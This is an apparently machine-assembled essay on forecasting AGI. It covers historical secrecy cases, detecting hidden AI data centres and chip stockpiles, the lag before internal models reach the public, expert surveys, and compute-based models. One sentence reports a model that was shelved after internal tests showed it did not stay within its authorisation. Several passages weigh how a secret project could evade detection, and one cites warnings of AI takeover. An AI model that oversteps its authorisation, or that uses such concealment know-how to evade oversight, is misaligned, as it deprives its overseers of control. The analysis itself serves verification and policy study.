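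According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies later passed on the design of the plutonium implosion bomb and information about enriching nuclear material, mostly out of political conviction. Several agencies shared the work of catching them, and the Manhattan Project needed scientists too badly to be selective. Its leaders also cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. The essay argues that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it.

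Flyorov's method would work badly on AI companies today. As recently as 2020, OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's architecture, training and data, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Leading companies now routinely withhold their best methods, so a missing paper no longer shows which of them has found something. An outsider might learn more from job moves, because a new government project would have to recruit well-known researchers from companies whose staff and investors would notice them leaving.

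### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ kept a much smaller secret for far longer. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, so governments had to deliver keys safely to every embassy and ship. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ argued that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle, because the receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. He did not know of any mathematical operation that would make this work.

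In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages with a key that can be made public. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In a toy version of the form that academics later published, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with a locking number, 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver uses the primes to work out that the unlocking number is 7. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen product of 600 digits.

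Cocks's GCHQ colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford announced the idea of public keys in 1976, and a team at MIT published a scheme almost identical to Cocks's in 1977. Secure communication on the internet came to rely partly on their methods. GCHQ disclosed its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ kept the method secret for 24 years, but its lead over the public lasted only about four. As far as outsiders know, the agency did not use the method in practice during that time.

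Cocks could work with pencil and paper, only a few colleagues had to know, and GCHQ had no customers waiting for a product. The Manhattan Project needed far more people and equipment, but its only customer was the government that wanted it secret, and wartime newspapers cooperated with censors.

An AI project could combine features of both cases. A few researchers might describe a new learning method in several pages and keep it secret for years, as GCHQ did. But if the method needed as much compute as today's models, they would have to build a facility closer in scale to Oak Ridge before they could use it.

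### What a large AI project leaves behind

The chips are the easiest thing to trace because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

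Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too. The largest hidden cluster would then have at most roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total. Even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The limit is less reliable for a government that can order its own chipmakers to falsify their records.

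Power is also hard to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022, at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A government could avoid the public grid by generating its own electricity, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, and uses building permits to find exact addresses. The images also show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, so outsiders may notice a site long before anyone trains a model there.

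Many people have to work on a large AI data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion, enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and a few thousand construction workers for about two years. A secret project could hide the computers' purpose from the builders but not from the researchers.

A full national effort would be even harder to finance secretly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that if the United States pooled its AI hardware, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, with future hardware costing around $230 billion a year, roughly twice the combined budget of all American intelligence agencies.

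Those agencies' activities in 2026 do not suggest a hidden lead. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the shortage of top chips was especially acute at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not set aside enough money for suitable facilities. The agencies ran their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, describes a secret funding package to relieve the shortage and reports that the agencies depended on Anthropic's models in the meantime. The package soon became public and would have paid for less than a third of the Abilene site. Officials could in theory invent a shortage to hide a successful project, but that project would still need chips from the same few suppliers.

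### The chance of finding a hidden data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how the traces of a data centre fade as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large site with its own power equipment | Good, and concealment is difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building | Mostly good if nobody hides it |
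| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

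The 10-megawatt cut-off comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found all the data centres above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites they look for may be deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

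No one has searched everywhere for data centres, and Epoch's catalogue of the largest sites covers only about 15% of frontier chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. A project could exploit this by splitting its chips among dozens of small buildings. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that an extremely decentralised network would probably need many accomplices, which would give investigators more people to question.

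The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that if one of them secretly trained AI on the remaining 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. But both estimates are for a world in which the two countries have signed a treaty, inspect each other's data centres and limit how capable AI may become, so they greatly understate the risk in a world without inspections.

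A hidden site would also start at a disadvantage in compute. Epoch calculates that its hypothetical national project could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the same rate per chip, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, some 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Since the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, companies would have reached that level around 2025. A hidden project of this size could overtake them only with a much better method.

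Even if outsiders can find a hidden site, they may not find it in time. Suppose a secret project needs two years to build its data centre and one more to develop AGI. If outsiders have a 42% chance of discovering it each year, it has about a 20% chance of staying hidden for all three years (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.2). If their chance is only 20% a year, the project has about a 50% chance of staying hidden.

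Nuclear inspection offers a rough comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that put the probability of detection at about 90%. The agency has trained inspectors and legal rights of access, but no international body has either for AI.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Satellites and sales records can show where chips are but not what they are doing, so a company can train a secret model in a known data centre. If anyone reaches AGI in secret by scaling, it will most likely be one of the companies that outsiders already watch, because they have the most compute and need to hide only how they use it.

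*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company might want to automate AI research in private if the automated systems could produce extremely powerful successors within a few months. The post also gives reasons why secrecy might fail. A company may need to serve its newest model to many customers in order to train a better one. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, so a government would have less reason to insist on secrecy. The risk of leaks grows with the importance of the discovery and the number of people who know.

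Leaks seem a more serious obstacle to secrecy than the need for customers. A company can get a lot of useful feedback from its own engineers and from problems with checkable answers, and it can keep earning money from last year's model. It could therefore quite plausibly keep a secret for a few months, but over several years too many researchers would take it with them to other jobs.

Three cases from 2026 show how companies came to hold better models than the public could use.

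Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by March, and the company announced the model in April. It gave access only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. METR tested an early version in March and added the result, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, to its public chart on 8 May. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5, a model for wider use, in June, so most customers were at least three months behind Anthropic's employees.

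On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had kept private, the same system behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Many came with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they could not find out how often the model had failed or how well it did anything else. The case also shows that a company raising money and recruiting staff has strong reasons to advertise an achievement if it can do so without giving away the method.

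A safety problem can evidently keep a strong model from the public even when its developer wants to sell it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. The public learned of this on 28 September from a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

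Older cases help to estimate the usual lag.

| Model | Known to exist inside the company | Public access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o3 | December 2024, first demonstration | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, staff use | June 2026 at the earliest, through Claude Fable 5 | At least 3 months |

Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and these models drew attention because their release took so long. Developers often ship smaller updates much faster. If three to seven months is typical for a major advance, the gap between internal and public models is large but not enormous. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best internal model would have a horizon about 1.8 to 3.8 times as long as the best public one. On the Epoch index, which rises 14 points a year, it would be about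 4 to 8 points ahead. A forecaster who extrapolates from released models should therefore make her date for the first AGI earlier by the length of the lag. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a bigger difference in ability.

Companies have little legal duty to reveal these models. The closest thing to such a duty is in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The largest developers must summarize any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and send the summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. Public-records law does not cover the summaries, and a developer need not announce that a model exists or say how capable it is. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump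 revoked the order in January 2025. European rules apply mainly to models that a developer places on the market.

Sarma and colleagues want companies to track how far AI has automated their own research, in a standard format that they could share if necessary. They think outside observers' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also acknowledge that a company might hesitate to go first because the figures could help its competitors or attract regulators.

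### How much the absence of evidence counts

Outsiders have found no convincing sign that anyone is hiding AGI. A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how reassuring this should be. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose she starts with a 2% chance that a hidden AGI exists, and thinks a project of that kind would leave no public sign 20% of the time. Imagine 10,000 possible worlds. In 200 of them somebody has a hidden AGI, and 40 of those worlds show no sign of it. The other 9,800 have no hidden AGI, and for simplicity none of them produces a false alarm. That makes 9,840 worlds without a sign, of which 40 contain a hidden AGI:

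P(hidden AGI | no sign) = (0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.4%

The absence of evidence has cut the probability to about a fifth of its starting value, but it cannot correct a bad starting estimate. Someone who began at 10% would end at about 2% and would still disagree with the first forecaster by a factor of five.

The 20% is reasonable for a project that has to build a new data centre over several years while people are looking for one, but much too low for a model that finished training last month inside a known company. Suppose a forecaster gives known companies a 10% chance of reaching AGI in the current year, equally likely in any month, and expects them to keep it private for four months. At the end of the year, there is a 3.3% chance that one of them reached it in the last four months and is still keeping it private. If half of such secrets leaked immediately, the chance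 would still be about 1.7%. On these numbers, a forecaster should worry more about a recent, undisclosed success at a known company than about an unknown laboratory.

The reassurance is also weaker if AGI needs little compute. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like method could reach human level with about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training. Two H100s could do that in 100 days at the rate in Epoch's calculation. They would cost about as much as a good car, and satellites would not detect them. The next table keeps the starting chance at 2% and varies only how easy the project is to hide.

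| Chance that a hidden AGI leaves no sign | Chance that one exists, given no sign |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% |

If a hidden project would go unnoticed 90% of the time, the forecaster learns almost nothing from seeing no sign of one. If she doesn't know which kind of method AGI requires, she can combine the estimates for both kinds. Suppose three quarters of the possible hidden projects would need a large data centre and go unnoticed 20% of the time, while a quarter would need little compute and go unnoticed 90% of the time. Then 37.5% of all hidden projects would leave no sign, and her probability that one exists would fall from 2% to about 0.8%. Low-compute projects would account for 60% of that remaining probability, up from 25%.

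Even without a method like Byrnes's, ordinary progress makes hiding easier. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts after five years instead of 130, which is close to the limit of what Clymer's program could find. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, matching that cluster's results would then take the equivalent of only about 400 H100s. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anybody could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

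A cheap method would be easier to hide, but its discoverers would find it harder to stay ahead. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to look for the same thing, and some of them would publish. The discoverers could also do only a limited amount with two chips. To run AGI on the scale of a large company's workforce, they would have to buy or rent thousands more, which would leave the traces that their training run had not. Even GCHQ's lead lasted only about four years, and far more people work on AI today than worked on public cryptography in the 1970s.

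## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect and how they have done

Few people can weigh the evidence on trends, theory, history and secrecy for themselves, so many rely on what experts expect. Researchers have often surveyed AI experts about when AGI will arrive, but rarely about how.

### Surveys about the method

In the best-known survey on how AGI might be reached, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

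The question covered every current approach to AI, though people often quote the result as a verdict on language models. It didn't define scaling, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether the term included reasoning models, which were only six months old when AAAI published the results.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the society's report listed weaknesses of existing systems, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and no structured memory for past episodes. Planning has improved most since then, if METR's time horizon is a fair measure of it, but models still learn little during use.

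Models have also become much better at research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what people produced with AI in ten days of November: the Riemann proof, a candidate framework for quantum gravity, a proposal for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and solutions to a series of combinatorics problems, some by a 16-year-old with her own AI pipeline. Inc. Russia cautions that independent experts have not yet checked many of these results. People still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. The November results should make the 76% less confident, but they don't show that scaling alone will reach AGI.

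The nearest thing to a follow-up is a survey of 103 researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was needed rose to 70%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The 52% is not directly comparable with the 76% who doubted scaling a year and a half earlier, because the questions, definitions and samples were different. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is also about ten points either way.

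In the Cybernews survey, about 22% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, for a total of 66% before rounding. Since 52% said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have said both that it needs one and that it is here or at most five years away. Those researchers evidently don't think that needing a breakthrough means a long wait.

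### Surveys about the date

AI Impacts has run the longest series of large surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

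AI Impacts published that edition in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released, so 2042 is a poor guide to what they would say now. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies.

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than all the progress between surveys. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), the medians were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. In the latest edition the gap was still 56 years. AI Impacts cannot fully explain it. Perhaps people who hear "occupation" picture a particular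 nurse or judge and think about whether anyone would replace her.

Sarma and colleagues report that smaller changes in wording can also move answers about the same milestone by 10 to 15 years.

The analysis adds further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 45% and 40%. Analysts could defensibly use either the average, 58%, which puts the combined median before 2040, or the middle answer, 45%, which puts it after 2040.

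In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute describes its monthly survey of the same group of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the experts' median as 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that this median is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The experts as a group therefore gave AGI only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

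Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expect much earlier dates. In July 2026, their forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general system, which must also show some skill with a robot. Sarma and colleagues note that the expected wait on questions like these had fallen from 50 years to about five.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Median |
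|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April and May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
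| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2032 |

Definitions explain only some of these differences. The institute's experts expect their milestone 18 years later than Metaculus's harder one, even though theirs involves no physical work and Metaculus's does. People who choose to forecast AI on a website probably expect more from AI than economists recruited by an institute.

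### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its forecasts used two milestones that are easy to confuse. The first is an automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second, which is harder to achieve, is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

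| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The second column shows that Kokotajlo forecast a harder milestone in the summer than in April, so the difference between the two forecasts doesn't necessarily mean he became less optimistic about the speed of AI.

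In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave two main reasons for the April change. METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5 months as they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one year. The lower requirement is his judgment about what the measurements mean, and at a doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

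The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to AGI as defined here, but more demanding, because the AI must outperform top experts.

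Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, pointed to July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on automation pointed to late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity to mid-2028. The project's own model, restricted to simulated futures that fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The dates are fairly close, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If that company is unusual, or its figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

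Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, rather than the measurement, though they call their search for the model's fault preliminary. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, which would have been much less unlikely under the model.

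The condition about a slowdown also matters, since AI companies had already paused some training in 2026. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. Her overall probability for 2027 is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

### Who moved in November, and who did not

Paul Christiano gave some of the starkest warnings in his lectures and interviews that month. thezvi reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes him as saying there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. We can't infer his median date for AGI from these warnings, because they describe what might happen.

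Ajeya Cotra was more cautious, calling her own extrapolation naive when it pointed to superintelligence within a year, and asking for far more and better evidence. Shane Legg reportedly raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the November science results, a modest change from the forecast he had held for years.

thezvi agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complained that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been describing the acceleration all along.

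Sceptics of an intelligence explosion had reasons not to change their minds. Mother Jones notes that one told readers METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. According to Mother Jones, even among people who worry about an AI takeover, most still thought the extreme risks were years away.

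### How past forecasts have done

No one can grade a forecast of AGI yet, but forecasters have made many predictions about the steps towards it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of these predictions with the results. Todd's own forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were higher than most, but AI progress still easily exceeded them on two tests.

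| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

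The time horizon forecast was out of date almost immediately. In April and May, the panel's experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published the result for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open.

Forecasts about mathematics missed by even more. In December 2024, the median forecast among AI Impacts respondents was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert saw a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. The Riemann proof came in November 2026. That alone doesn't show that the 20% estimate was wrong, but Todd describes misses on several measures, nearly all in the same direction, which are harder to attribute to chance.

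However, the misses are not independent. FrontierMath, competitive programming and famous theorems all require the same ability to solve problems with checkable answers, so a forecaster who underestimated that ability would have been wrong about all of them. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The record therefore suggests raising expert forecasts of progress a good deal for checkable tasks, and less for the rest of what AGI has to do.

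At least one forecast of a test score was too high. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 81%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were mainly grading their own scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a rapid takeoff during 2027. The team considered that the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were later. By February 2026, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the figure was nearer 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion, and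 overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

That is a good record for such a detailed scenario, but the scenario's most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, has proved hard to grade. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speed-up was behind schedule, but in November they took METR's estimate to mean that it was five months ahead. The true speed-up may have risen quickly in between, but estimates are also very uncertain, so the scenario could look late or early depending on which estimate they use.

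Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took 6 to 18 months. His assessment is generous in at least one case. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and he appeared to mean all code, not only Anthropic's. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said AI was writing over 80% of the company's own code.

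The choice of period also affects such verdicts. Todd's scoring covers 18 months in which AI advanced unusually fast, but over a decade, enthusiasts have made serious mistakes as well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. Several companies also promised that driverless cars would be everywhere by about 2020.

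Some forecasts are too vague to grade. Jason Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, he will have to decide what "AGI 2027" meant after he knows what happened.

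The AI Impacts medians also moved earlier in every round, a weakness we can see without waiting for AGI. A forecaster who expects her next estimate to be five years earlier than her current one already has a reason to change it now.

### Who gets asked, and who talks to whom

The results of researcher surveys depend heavily on who answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Respondents to the AAAI survey were mostly academics. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few company researchers as well, because it finds people through their publications and the companies publish less than they used to.

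The mix of respondents could change a survey's result substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of academics and 40% of company researchers doubt that scaling will work. Among the AAAI survey's academic and company respondents, 71% would then be doubters. If the proportions of the two groups were reversed, the figure would be 49%, which is no longer a majority.

AI company staff know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work there. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of the difference must come from what the staff see every day, and some probably comes from people who expect little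 from AI rarely applying to Anthropic, but the survey cannot separate the two effects.

The people who changed their forecasts in November also know one another and read the same reports. Cotra works at METR, whose estimate was the AI Futures Project's largest single reason for its new forecast, and she is married to Christiano. Sarma and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for their feedback. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of rapid change, so these contacts don't necessarily produce agreement. But when several people change their forecasts because of one report, those changes together reflect only one new piece of evidence.

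Statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. A survey of thousands can therefore measure opinion among AI researchers very precisely and still be a weak guide to the date of AGI.

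Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is less convincing because the methods aren't independent. Metaculus users can read the surveys, and both they and the modellers follow METR's results. Herding may add to the agreement, since it is less embarrassing for a forecaster to be wrong along with everyone else than to be wrong alone.

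### Dates without routes

Two forecasters can give the same date in a survey but disagree about how AGI will arrive. One might think that scaling will work but will take until 2035. The other might think that scaling will fail but that there is an even chance of a breakthrough by 2035. If language models stopped improving next year, the first should move her date much later, while the second would hardly need to change hers.

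A few surveys have asked about the speed of progress, which gives a little more evidence about the path. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting said 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% for a future in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. That is still low, which suggests that the forecasters expected experiments or other bottlenecks to hold research back even then.

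The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered three scenarios for 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave "rapid" progress a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI develops new cures for cancer by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter objected that this summary misreports the answers. The experts estimated how likely each scenario was to match 2030 best, and a world can be closest to the rapid scenario without containing everything in it. Even a correct figure would not identify the cause, because either a new learning method or automated research on the current method could bring rapid progress.

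These surveys are even less informative about secret development. Metaculus's questions concern publicly announced systems, and the institute's date depends on most of its panellists agreeing that AGI exists. If a company kept AGI private at first, both groups would correctly record the later date when the public found out.

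## Models that put weights on the routes

Anyone who builds a model to forecast AGI has to decide what AGI depends on, whereas a researcher answering a survey can give a date without deciding how AGI will arrive. Readers can then change the model's assumption and see how the date moves. Three well-known models base their forecasts on very different quantities: the compute AGI might need, the number of years people have failed to build it, and the speed at which current systems are improving.

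### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute 2020 methods would need to produce transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. For comparison, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require something close to AGI.

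The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation might be necessary. The answer depends on whether one counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up or the much larger amount evolution did before that. She used six estimates, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The central estimates below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

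| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a growing person | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with brain-like computing power has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
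| Long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | AI needs as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | AI needs even more | – | 10% |

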